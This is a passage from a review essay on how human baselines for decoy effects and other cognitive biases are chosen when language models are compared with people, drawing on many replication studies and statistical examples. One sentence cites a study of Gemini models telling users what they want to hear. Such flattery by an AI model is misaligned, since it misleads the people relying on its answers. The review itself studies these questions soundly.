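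Brendl and colleagues tested the idea with a photograph of olive oil bottles. A big bottle cost more than a small one, and the decoy was a bottle of either size that was only partly full. Without a decoy, 42.5% of people chose the big bottle. Adding a partly filled big bottle raised that to 69.9%, and adding a partly filled small one reduced it to 19.9%. If we leave out the few people who chose a decoy, as they did, the relative share of the target is 0.75, far above the average for the 1982 products described by numbers. The effect persisted when they added price tags and when they stacked the bottles with the competitor between the target and the decoy.

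Attributes without amounts gave the opposite result. In an experiment with company logos, the decoy shared the target's typeface but had badly spaced letters, and the target's share fell from 55% to 46%. With arrow signs, a distorted arrow in the target's colours reduced the target's share from 40.3% to 31.5%. Only 1.5% of those who saw the decoy logo chose it, and only 0.2% chose the decoy arrow, so mistaking the decoy for a good option can't explain these reversals, although the decoy may still have tainted the target. Brendl and colleagues had registered their predictions for these experiments in advance.

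The distinction between amounts and other qualities explains much of the earlier disagreement, but not all of it. The shaded part of a probability wheel is an amount, and Frederick and colleagues found no decoy effect with it. Brendl and colleagues ran a similar test in which a ball came to rest on a table and won money if it landed on the white part. They found a real but small effect, with a relative share of 0.55, or a gain of roughly 5 points over no decoy. Frederick and colleagues' two wheel experiments together give a gain of about 1 point, with an interval from −6 to 8. That interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one Brendl and colleagues found, so the several hundred people tested were too few to show that the effect is absent with a wheel.

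The results on picture quality are harder to reconcile. Brendl and colleagues found a clear effect when students compared printed photographs of different sizes and resolutions, but Frederick and colleagues found none when they used blurred television pictures in a much larger web survey.

Some researchers have tested for the decoy effect in tasks that don't involve preference. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood and colleagues, 2013) reports the effect when people only had to pick the rectangle with the largest area, where one answer is correct. Frederick and colleagues failed to reproduce it with picnickers, though several other teams have since succeeded. The latest failure is by Ibarra and Suri (2025), who predicted a decoy effect in perceptual choices but found no reliable one, according to *Rhesus Monkeys Fall for the Decoy Effect in a Perceptual Discrimination Task*, an entry in FORRT's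 online record of replications. FORRT lists the result as a failed replication of research on monkeys, so it is weak evidence about the consumer choices that most human baselines describe.

An average near zero in such tasks can also result from opposite effects cancelling out. Evans and colleagues reanalysed a set of rectangle judgments by the order of the shapes. Three of the six possible orders produced a strong decoy effect, one produced little or none, and the two with the competitor in the middle produced a strong reversal.

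### The 2025 test

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, set out to vary several of these features in one experiment. In a registered report, the journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication.

The study included 2,293 people in the US, recruited through an online platform. Of these, 297 saw only pairs of options and 1,996 saw sets of three. Each person answered 12 questions about six products: highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars. Every product appeared once with numbers in a table and once with bar charts. Some people saw each option's attributes grouped together, while others saw the options grouped by attribute to make comparison easier. The target, competitor and decoy appeared in all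 six possible orders, which gave 24 three-option conditions across the two formats and two layouts.

The target's relative share was significantly above 0.5 in 23 of the 24 tests, after correction for multiple testing. The shares ranged from 0.544 to 0.701. The lowest was also above 0.5 but missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.008, against 0.002).

| Feature | Version | Relative share of the target |
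|---|---|---|
| Format | Numbers | 0.623 |
| | Bar charts | 0.582 |
| Layout | Grouped by option | 0.602 |
| | Grouped by attribute | 0.603 |
| Order | Decoy, target, competitor | 0.661 |
| | Competitor, target, decoy | 0.612 |
| | Target, decoy, competitor | 0.609 |
| | Competitor, decoy, target | 0.600 |
| | Decoy, competitor, target | 0.572 |
| | Target, competitor, decoy | 0.561 |

The effect was weaker with bar charts, as Frederick and colleagues would predict, but it did not disappear. Layout made no difference on average, whereas in an earlier experiment the effect vanished when the display grouped attributes by option. Hasan and colleagues suggest that participants in longer experiments may resort to shortcuts that are more sensitive to layout.

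The order of the options mattered most. The effect was weakest in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy, as in the rectangle task, though here it only shrank. This is probably because people compare neighbouring options, and the target wins any direct comparison with the decoy. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) builds this idea into a mathematical model of attention. In simulations, the decoy effect appears if people spend more time comparing similar options, and the model is meant to explain why rearranging the options can cancel or reverse the effect.

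The 24 results differ by more than chance would explain. Their mean is 0.60, and their standard deviation is about 0.04 after sampling error is removed. This variation comes from the display alone, since the products were the same throughout and the participants came from the same pool.

The experiment was large, but all its options had explicit attribute values, even in the bar charts, so it did not repeat the tests with mouldy fruit, drinks or brand names. It shows that the effect is reliable for products described by two quantities, but the failures to replicate it with other kinds of product still stand.

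### Products chosen because they worked

Hasan and colleagues took three of their six products from a 2014 experiment by Noguchi and Stewart, in which those products had produced strong decoy effects. The target's relative share in that experiment was 0.82 for paper towels, 0.80 for highlighters and 0.64 for walking shoes. The other three products (apartments, laptops and cars) had new attribute values.

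Hasan and colleagues analysed the old and new products separately. They left the shoes out of both groups because they had miscopied a decoy's comfort score as 26 instead of 58. The old products gave a significant effect in 20 of the 24 conditions and the new ones in 11. The average relative share was about 0.64 for the old products and 0.58 for the new ones.

The count of 11 makes the new products look less reliable than they were, since all 24 of their results were above 0.5. With about 450 choices per condition and such a strict threshold, results would be significant only slightly more than half the time even if the true value were always 0.58. The difference between 0.64 and 0.58 is the better summary, and a separate test confirmed that the old products produced the stronger effect.

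Hasan and colleagues mention selection as one possible reason. For example, suppose a researcher tests 20 products on 100 people each. The true relative shares average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and sampling error adds a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the product with the strongest result will show a share of about 0.66, but its true share will be only about 0.58, because its high result is probably partly luck.

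Selection inflates the baseline twice in this example. Testing the product on a new sample of people removes the luck in the first result, which brings it down from 0.66 to 0.58. But 0.58 is still above the 0.55 of a typical product, and adding more participants won't correct that, because this product really does produce an unusually strong effect.

The old products showed a similar pattern. The figures for paper towels and highlighters fell from about 0.81 in 2014 to 0.64 in the new test, while the figure for shoes, which started lower, barely changed (0.64 to 0.62). Selection is only one possible cause. Noguchi and Stewart arranged the options in a triangle, for instance. The old products were also cheap everyday goods with attributes in different units, while the new ones had both attributes on the same ten-point scale, which may encourage people to compare one attribute directly with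 the other.

Whatever the cause, the human baseline depends heavily on which products a researcher reuses. A relative share of 0.81 corresponds to a gap of 62 points between the two decoy conditions, 0.64 to a gap of 27, and 0.58 to a gap of about 15. A system with a gap of 30 points would look about half as biased as people if the baseline were 62 points, and about twice as biased if it were 15.

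### How large the human effect is

*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers on the decoy effect and two related effects. All three were robust in relative share, but the decoy effect was weak in absolute share. Part of the reason is that absolute share counts choices of the decoy and relative share leaves them out. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, about 6% of choices apparently went to the decoy, so a relative share of 0.60 means an absolute share of about 57%, against an average of 50% without a decoy. The gain is 10 points in relative share and 7 in absolute share. At the same relative share, the absolute gain would have disappeared if people had chosen the decoy more than about 17% of the time.

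Cai and Pleskac also note that nearly all the studies used the same arrangement of attribute values, so even the robust result covers only a small part of the possible choices.

The effect can also depend on which option the decoy favours. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, an older meta-analysis with an added experiment, found violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. In the experiment, one group of participants showed the same pattern and a less traditional group showed the reverse. A study that uses decoys for only one of the two options may therefore get a different result from a study that uses them for both, and the direction of the difference may depend on the participants.

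The next table puts the main results on one scale. The gap is one option's share when the decoy favours it minus its share when the decoy favours its rival.

| Source and products | Presentation | Relative share of the target | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, six products | Numbers | 0.59 | 18 |
| Noguchi and Stewart, paper towels and highlighters | Numbers | 0.81 | 62 |
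| Hasan and colleagues, the same two products | Numbers | 0.66 | 32 |
| Hasan and colleagues, the same two products | Bar charts | 0.61 | 22 |
| Hasan and colleagues, three new products | Numbers | 0.59 | 17 |
| Hasan and colleagues, three new products | Bar charts | 0.57 | 14 |
| Brendl and colleagues, oil bottles | Photograph | 0.75 | 50 |
| Brendl and colleagues, photo prints | Actual prints | 0.64 | 28 |
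| Brendl and colleagues, seats in an auditorium | Seating chart | 0.59 | 19 |
| Brendl and colleagues, game of chance | Drawn tables | 0.55 | 11 |

The logos and arrow signs can't go in the table because only one option ever served as the target, but their results would lie on the other side of zero.

The evidence for a decoy effect in people is good when the options differ in visible or stated amounts, and poor when they differ in taste, style or brand. Even in the first group, the effect has no single size. For consumer goods described with numbers, the 1982 average is close to the results for Hasan and colleagues' new products, so a relative share of about 0.6 is a fair expectation for a new product of that kind. That figure is too imprecise for calculating how many times larger or smaller an AI's effect is. Among the numerical displays in the 2025 test, the relative share was about 0.69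 when the order was decoy, target, competitor and 0.57 when it was target, competitor, decoy. The target therefore led the competitor by 38 points in the first order and 14 in the second, so a human baseline that ignores the order of the options could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

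## Decoy effects in language models, set against different human results

Most decoy tests on language models copy the format of the 1982 experiment with beers and other products. Few include human participants, so the human baseline usually comes from cited studies, and it matters which ones the researchers choose.

### Products with prices and ratings

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked whether the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot also makes it more biased. That training includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and responses, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. They compared raw and tuned models from three families and added GPT-4 as a newer reference.

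Each prompt listed brands with a price and a quality rating, asked which one the model would choose and ended with "Answer:". The products were frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, with prices from American shopping sites. Itzhak and colleagues varied the values, the wording and the order of the options to produce 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 with a decoy. They picked the products once, rather than testing several and keeping those that worked.

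Their bias score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without the decoy. They calculated it separately for targets that were the more expensive option and those that were the cheaper one. The table gives both scores in percentage points, along with their simple average.

| Model | Expensive target | Cheaper target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (raw GPT-3) | −15 | −17 | −16 |
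| DaVinci-002 (tuned) | −13 | −8 | −10.5 |
| DaVinci-003 (tuned, with human feedback) | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| T5 (raw) | 2 | −15 | −6.5 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | −18 | 20 | 1 |
| Mistral (raw) | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 24 | −3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 (shown one unrelated example first) | 38 | 5 | 21.5 |

The tuned models score higher on average than their raw versions, as Itzhak and colleagues conclude. But some of the negative scores come from using the target's absolute share. DaVinci almost always chose whichever option came last. Across all orders, the target is last in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option ones, so a model that always chose the last option would score 33 − 50 = −17 points. The target's relative share would be 0.5, which means no decoy effect.

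Flan-T5's −18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model chose the target, the expensive product, nearly every time, so the target's share could hardly rise. When an even more expensive decoy was added, the model sometimes chose that decoy instead. If all the lost choices went to the decoy, the target's relative share stayed near 100%.

Itzhak and colleagues compare their scores only with the direction of the human effect, not its size. Compared roughly with the average gain of 9.2 points in the 1982 experiment, Mistral-Instruct looks about as biased as people and GPT-4 more than twice as biased. But GPT-4's figure is the average of two scores that differ widely, and the people and the models saw different products.

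Later papers can compare such a result with a more definite human figure than the original study gave. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes the findings of Itzhak and colleagues as consistent with "20-30% choice shifts" in people. If that means percentage points, it is more than twice the 1982 average and about three to four times the gain in absolute share in Hasan and colleagues' experiment. Only two of the 16 scores in the table fall in that range.

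### Job candidates and maps of decoys

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair and experienced recruiter. One prompt was for a nursing job that required two equally important skills.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
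| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The model had to answer with a single letter. The other jobs were welder, house cleaner, software developer, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. For the last two, one of the qualifications was a degree instead of a number of years. GPT-3.5 gave access to the probability of each answer, so Valkanova and Yordanov used those directly. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4 for each of the six orders of the candidates, or 600 per condition.

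The decoy raised the target's probability of being chosen for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, which showed no significant effect for the mechanical engineer job. The average effect was larger with GPT-4. The order of the candidates could matter a great deal. In one order for the nursing job, adding the decoy took GPT-4 from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it.

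They then tried the decoy at every combination of qualifications, from one to eight years of experience and from a certificate to a postdoc, and mapped the results for each job. Some of these decoys were better qualified than the target, so they specified in the prompt that those candidates had no valid work permit. Researchers call such unavailable options phantom decoys.

In the maps, extra candidates worse than only the target tended to help the target, and those worse than only the competitor tended to help the competitor. Candidates worse than both made little difference. Phantom decoys also sometimes helped the target. GPT-3.5 responded mainly to decoys in a small area of the map, while GPT-4 responded to a wider range, but less evenly.

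The results for the mechanical engineer job show why the decoy's position matters when measuring bias. In the first experiment, the target had a PhD and the decoy a master's degree. Giving the decoy a PhD too, so that it matched the target on education, made GPT-4 significantly more likely to choose the target. The first decoy would support a finding of no bias and the second a finding of clear bias, for the same model and the same job. Reporting only the position with the strongest effect would exaggerate the effect, much as human studies do when they reuse products that have already worked. Valkanova and Yordanov cite research in which badly placed decoys had no effect on people or reversed the usual effect, so a human comparison should place the decoy where it was placed for the model.

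With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when pronouns gave the decoy and the target the same gender, a detail that should have been irrelevant. A long warning explaining the decoy effect and how to avoid it did not significantly reduce the bias in either model, but the test used only six jobs and could easily have missed a modest reduction.

Valkanova and Yordanov mention the two sets of failed replications from 2014, then cite Huber and colleagues' reply to say that the effect reliably appears when studies keep the main features of the design. The 2025 test with people supports this for candidates described by years of experience, but it is weaker evidence about full CVs. Their best evidence for full CVs is a 1999 hiring experiment by Slaughter, Sinar and Highhouse, in which people watched candidates on video, without any numbers, and still showed the effect. They conclude that the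 models are biased "similarly to human recruiters", which is reasonable as a claim about the direction of the bias, but they give no human effect size.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few studies have tested decoy effects in more recent models. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, used GPT-4 to generate choices between phones, holidays, job candidates and other options. Adding the decoy raised the target's share by about 4 points in GPT-4o, 13 in the larger Llama 3 model and 10 in the smaller one, but lowered it by about 39 points in GPT-4o-mini. Telling GPT-4o to be conscientious increased the decoy's effect to 23 points.

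That −39 may not be a reversed decoy effect. In the phone template, the target costs $800 or $900, while the decoy can cost as little as $600 with the same camera and memory. The decoy can also have a larger battery, 3,500 mAh compared with the target's 3,000. If He and Liu used every combination of the listed values, some of their decoys were good buys, and a model that chose them wasn't making a mistake.

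*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) has the closest match between people and models. Each digital twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to over 500 questions and asked to respond as that person would. In the decoy study, 501 people and their 501 twins faced the same choices between printers, between televisions and between phone plans, all described in text by price and quality. The items were new, so the model couldn't have seen them in training.

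People showed the decoy effect (a coefficient of 0.18 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.01), while the twins' coefficient was negative but not significant (−0.24, p = 0.10). The two coefficients differ by 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.16 if they are independent, so people were probably more susceptible than the twins. But the twins' overall odds of choosing the target were also roughly 17 times those of people. Like Flan-T5, they may have favoured the target so strongly without a decoy that adding one could make little difference. Using each option as the target equally often would have avoided this problem.

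Decoys can also affect choices outside shopping, such as which road to take. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that, in a traffic simulation, adding an inferior road raised the share of travellers on the road that dominated it from 69% to 74% in one setting and from 55% to 66% in another. Excluding the 1 or 2% who took the inferior road, the dominating road's relative shares were about 0.76 and 0.67. Because the same road was always the target, the appropriate baselines are its shares without the decoy, 0.69 and 0.55, rather than 0.5, so the gains are roughly 7 and 12 points.

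Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested a different kind of context on much newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium product after a cue that presented the purchase as, for example, a treat or a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium product more often after the cues that suggested pleasure. But the model also became less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as their theory of human choice predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Context can evidently still sway newer models, but their choices may shift in the same direction as people's for a different reason.

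No one seems to have run decoy tests yet on agents that look at web pages or images. The nearest evidence comes from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), in which Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave shopping agents screenshots of a mock store. In some trials, the products were identical except that one had a customer rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated product 71.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Tests on agents that miss such small differences may need a more obviously inferior decoy, and these agents may sometimes buy the decoy itself.

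The table shows what human evidence the main decoy studies use, and whether their results can be put on the scale used for people.

| Study | Human evidence | Failed replications | Relative share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | Cites the 1982 experiment | Not mentioned | Not from the bias scores, which leave out how often models chose the decoy |
| Valkanova and Yordanov | Cites the 1982 experiment and studies of hiring | Mentioned, with Huber and colleagues' reply | Only roughly, from graphs, if the models rarely chose the decoy |
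| He and Liu | Cites earlier decoy research | Not mentioned | Not from the bias scores alone |
| Peng and colleagues | 501 people, same items | Not mentioned in the decoy study | Should be possible from the public data |

### One result, several verdicts

Suppose a model chooses between two products described by numbers, and each is the target in half of the trials. It picks the target 65 times, the competitor 35 times and the decoy never. The target's relative share is 0.65, so each product's share is 30 percentage points higher when it is the target than when it is the competitor.

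| Human baseline | Relative share in people | Gap in points | The model's bias looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, new products, numbers | 0.59 | 17 | Nearly twice as large |
| Hasan and colleagues, paper towels and highlighters, numbers | 0.66 | 32 | About equal |
| Noguchi and Stewart, the same two products in 2014 | 0.80 to 0.82 | 60 to 64 | About half as large |
| Frederick and colleagues, photographs and other natural products | No reliable effect | About 0 | Larger, but with no meaningful multiple |

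A paper could cite a real human experiment whether its title described AI as more susceptible to decoys than people, less susceptible or about the same. Restricting the baseline to experiments with photographs would still leave the comparison unsettled, because people showed a 50-point gap with Brendl and colleagues' photograph of oil bottles.

Other human results widen the range further. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target 52% of the time on average, a gap of only 4 points. Against that baseline, the model would be more than seven times as biased. Yet one of those people chose the target 68% of the time. In *Attract the best*, adding a decoy raised the target's relative share from 52.5% to 76.0% for unhealthy food products and from 54.2% to 72.7% for a mixed set, but lowered it from 53.4% to 42.0% for healthy ones. The model's gain from adding a decoy would be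 about 15 points, which is smaller than both human gains and in the opposite direction from the result for healthy products.

The model's figure is uncertain too. With 100 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.56 to 0.74, which includes both 0.59 and 0.66. With 1,000 choices, it would narrow to about 0.62 to 0.68, putting the model clearly above 0.59 and below 0.80. More data from the model would therefore make the conflicting conclusions more certain without showing which baseline to use.

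### Prompts made of numbers

Experimenters have good reasons to use numbers in text prompts. A model that reads only text can't taste a drink or see a dirty window, but a decoy with the same price as the target and a lower rating is certain to be inferior. Numbers also make it easy to fill a template with thousands of combinations, as Itzhak and colleagues did.

This means models usually receive the decoy in a form that tends to produce a strong and reliable effect in people. A fair human baseline must also describe the options in numbers, preferably in the same layout. A prompt normally lists the options one below another. The American Marketing Association's *Horizontal product displays make the decoy effect more powerful* reports that 11 studies with people found a stronger effect when products appeared side by side. A human result from a side-by-side table could therefore be too high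 a baseline for a model that reads a list.

An agent and a shopper may also see the same product in different forms. Some agents receive a plain list of prices and ratings, while a person sees photographs and brand names. For those agents, a test with numbers is fairly realistic. To learn whether delegating a purchase makes a decoy more effective, researchers should compare the agent with people using the ordinary shop, even though the presentations differ. They should give both the list if they want to know whether the model is more biased than a person with the same information.

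People may show decoy effects in ordinary shops. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* reports them in real wine purchases, although the researchers had to infer which bottles each customer could have chosen from. Wine has a price and a perceived quality, so this result may not apply to products that differ mainly in taste or style.

For hiring, Valkanova and Yordanov suggest that an old CV left in a database could act as a decoy for the same person's current one, and that applicants might even submit a weaker fake CV as a decoy. Their results make this worth testing, but as they acknowledge, a real CV contains many qualifications that are hard to compare, and one applicant seldom beats another on all of them. Measuring the risk would require testing models on full CVs, with and without the weaker duplicate. Comparing it with the risk from human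 recruiters would require giving recruiters the same files.

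## What changes when the participant is a model

Giving people and a model the same list of products removes one difference between the two tests, but a second is harder to remove. The human result averages over many people, while the model's result usually averages over many answers from one system. The two sets of answers can have the same size and even the same average, but they vary for different reasons.

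### A thousand answers from one respondent

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and draws one at random according to those probabilities. With a temperature setting near 0, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, and higher settings make less probable answers more common. If the prompt stays the same, repeated runs differ only because of these draws.

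Many researchers nevertheless count each run as a participant. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, collected 1,000 responses for each setup and treated them as a synthetic sample. This is closer to asking one person the same question 1,000 times and erasing their memory after each answer, which would show how consistent that person is but not how much people differ.

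This problem arises in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, whose benchmark, PsyAgentBench, tests models for the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. The benchmark compares a model's estimates with the model's other runs. The estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points too low, the reverse of the human effect, because the runs agreed with one another far more than people do. For example, if 80% of a model's runs share a preference, an estimate of 65% is too low for the runs but may be accurate for people.

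### Runs, wordings, items and models

A model's answers can vary for several reasons, and each has a different equivalent in a human experiment.

| What varies | Example | Closest equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The same prompt goes to the same model again | One person answers again without remembering the first answer |
| Prompt wordings | The label "Case 1" becomes "(A)" | A reworded questionnaire |
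| Items | An anchoring question concerns Chicago instead of Mount Everest | The same change of question |
| Models | Llama 3 replaces GPT-4o | Different people, but only loosely |
| Personas | The prompt describes a nurse of 45 or a student of 20 | Different people, as the model portrays them |

The spread in a human sample comes from differences between people and from each person's inconsistency. Repeated runs of one model can imitate only the inconsistency. Different models are separate respondents, but a study rarely includes more than about 20 of them, and they were trained on much the same text.

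Mixing models doesn't make them respond like a sample of people either. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments and ran them on ten models. One version used a randomly chosen model for each answer, and this mixture agreed with the human conclusions less often than a typical single model did. Mixing added noise within each condition without making the differences between conditions more like those in people.

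Personas bring the spread of models' answers closer to the human one. In a pilot study that reran parts of Many Labs 2 on models, Wong and Maier found that personas made the variance of the answers 2.4 times as large (*Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*). But simulated respondents can still be far too alike. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that they kept only about 24% of the variance found among people in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll.

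Changes of wording affect people and models differently. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes a test of whether GPT-4 could follow another person's false belief. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. Relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)" can also change a model's moral judgments. Yet models may not respond to changes that alter people's answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites an experiment in which small edits changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their ratings accordingly, while models gave nearly the same ratings.

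More runs cannot make up for too few wordings or items. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how far Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt resembled one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.171. The usual correction divides the number of responses by the design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where m is the average number of responses per prompt, about 25, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The result is about 5.15, so the 8,830 responses carried as much information as roughly 1,716 independent ones. Confidence intervals that ignored the repetition were about 2.3 times too narrow.

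The opposite mistake is to run each prompt only once. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a difference between two prompts' outputs may then be due only to random sampling.

### How similar answers inflate d

Because d divides a shift by the spread of the answers, it exaggerates the bias of a model whose answers vary little. Suppose a change of wording moves the average answer by 5 points for both people and a model. If the standard deviation is 10 for the people's answers and 2 for the model's, d is 0.5 for the people and 2.5 for the model.

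The statistic d is undefined when all the answers are identical, because the standard deviation is zero. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Every simulated respondent said "Never" when asked how often they rode a bicycle, so the question had to be left out of a standardized comparison.

Differences in variance can substantially distort d in either direction. The simulated World Values Survey respondents kept 24% of the human variance, and so 49% of the standard deviation, which would make d about twice the human value for a shift of the same size. Wong and Maier's personas had 2.4 times the human variance, and so 1.55 times the standard deviation, which would reduce d by about a third for the same shift.

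To test the role of temperature, Saynova and colleagues ran 14 of the 28 experiments in Many Labs 2 on GPT-4o and three small open models at several temperatures. At the two lowest settings, 0.1 and 0.5, they found 12 effect sizes above 4.0, the largest being 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2, or in the original studies it repeated, exceeded 2.0. Most effect sizes fell as the temperature rose.

Raising the temperature until a model's answers vary as much as people's doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.5, two of the models gave so many unusable answers that only five of the 14 experiments were left. In three cases, changing the temperature reversed a significant effect, and the reversed effect was also significant. One of these was Mistral 7B's less-is-better effect, which people show strongly.

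Temperature can also distort results in percentage points. If a model picks one of two answers in a single word, without reasoning first, and would choose the first with probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the probability is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

A framing gap measured at one temperature is a poor guide to the gap at another. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses the safe option 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At a temperature of 0.1, the figures become 98% and 2%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 97. But if the original figures are 70% and 60%, both rise above 98%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 2.

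### Published experiments, rerun on models

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), the largest test of models as stand-ins for participants, repeated 156 published experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects replicated, as did 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The effects were two to three times as large as in people, measured by Fisher's Z, a transformed correlation.

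*Can AI replace human subjects?*, an earlier version that tested only GPT-4, reports that only about 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect. These results support the claim that models often shift in the same direction as people, but not the claim that GPT-4 is two or three times as biased. For the same shift, halving the spread of the answers doubles d and so roughly doubles Fisher's Z, which grows almost in proportion to d when effects are modest. Answers as uniform as those of the simulated survey respondents could therefore produce most of the reported difference without any larger shift. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li suggests that the shift between groups is larger and the spread within them is smaller, because the model stays essentially the same from call to call.

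Uniform answers may also explain why 68% to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people became significant in models. Suppose a wording moves answers by half a point and each condition has 200 answers. With a standard deviation of 10, the shift is half its standard error, which is not significant. With a standard deviation of 2, the same shift is 2.5 standard errors, which is significant. Cui and colleagues mention cleaner data as one possible reason for these results, but also warn that models may exaggerate effects.

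Results for Many Labs 2 experiments are less encouraging. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* tested GPT-3.5 on them but could analyse only eight, of which the model replicated three (37.5%). According to Saynova and colleagues, the model sometimes gave the same answer in every run, so no effect size could be calculated. In Wong and Maier's pilot, models with personas agreed with the human replications 37.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for models without personas.

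In Saynova and colleagues' tests at a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3 8B reproduced only half of the effects that had replicated in people, and none that had not. GPT-4o did worse on both counts. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports better results for large models in a similar test of nine operations management experiments. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine, while a much smaller one failed on six.

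Agreement on whether an effect exists doesn't imply agreement on its size. Liu and colleagues compared effect sizes across their 12 experiments using a score that reaches 1 only if a model's effects match the human ones exactly. Perfect replication with human samples of the original sizes would score about 0.93 because of sampling error. The best model scored 0.265. Models scored low mainly because the effects that were large in people were often not the ones that were large in models, rather than because the models' effects were too large overall. The correlation between human and model effect sizes was never above 0.31.

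How biased a model is relative to people on a framing test is a poor guide to how it compares with them on anchoring, so it is risky to sum up a model as, say, "twice as biased as people".

The same model can respond much more strongly than people to one feature of a task and ignore another. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. They gave three models a description of each participant and the same headlines, then ran the same analysis on the human and model ratings.

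| Respondent | Share of variance explained by seeing labels | Extra accuracy given to headlines from one's own political side, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | About 0 |

GPT-5.2 was close to the human result on both measures. Llama responded far more strongly to the labels than people did, and not at all to politics. Its response to the labels was 56 times the human one by share of variance, but about eight times by a rough conversion to d (0.90 against 0.11 for people). The ratios differ because the share of variance grows roughly with the square of the shift.

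A model chosen because its answers look like people's can still miss the difference between conditions. Suppose people rate a policy at 50 under one wording and 55 under another. A model that gives 70 and 75 is 20 points off each time but shows the same 5-point shift. A model that gives 52 and 51 is much closer on both ratings but shifts in the wrong direction.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) evaluates three models on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in a test of climate change messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple statistical methods fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects (rank correlation 0.10). Showing the models answers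 from similar people improved their predictions of individuals but made their estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

Simulated people are therefore a poor source for a human baseline. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a model's success on one set of experiments cannot rule out systematic errors on the next. They see more promise in using answers from a smaller sample of real people to correct the errors in a model's predictions. If the method's assumptions hold, this can make the estimate for humans more precise, but it still requires human participants.

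### Naming the experiment

A model's training data includes accounts of the experiments researchers run on it. A model that shows a framing effect in the disease problem may be responding to the wording, or it may be reproducing the answers textbooks describe. People can recognize famous experiments too, but few have read as many accounts of them as the training data contains.

PsyAgentBench, which Joy Bose released in August 2026, is designed to separate these explanations. Each experiment has one version that uses the textbook task and another with the same structure but invented content, such as a fictional logistics failure in place of the disease outbreak. In half of the trials the prompt names the experiment, for example as a study of anchoring bias, and in the other half it presents the task as routine. Some prompts also include a sentence giving the model an agreeable or disagreeable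 personality.

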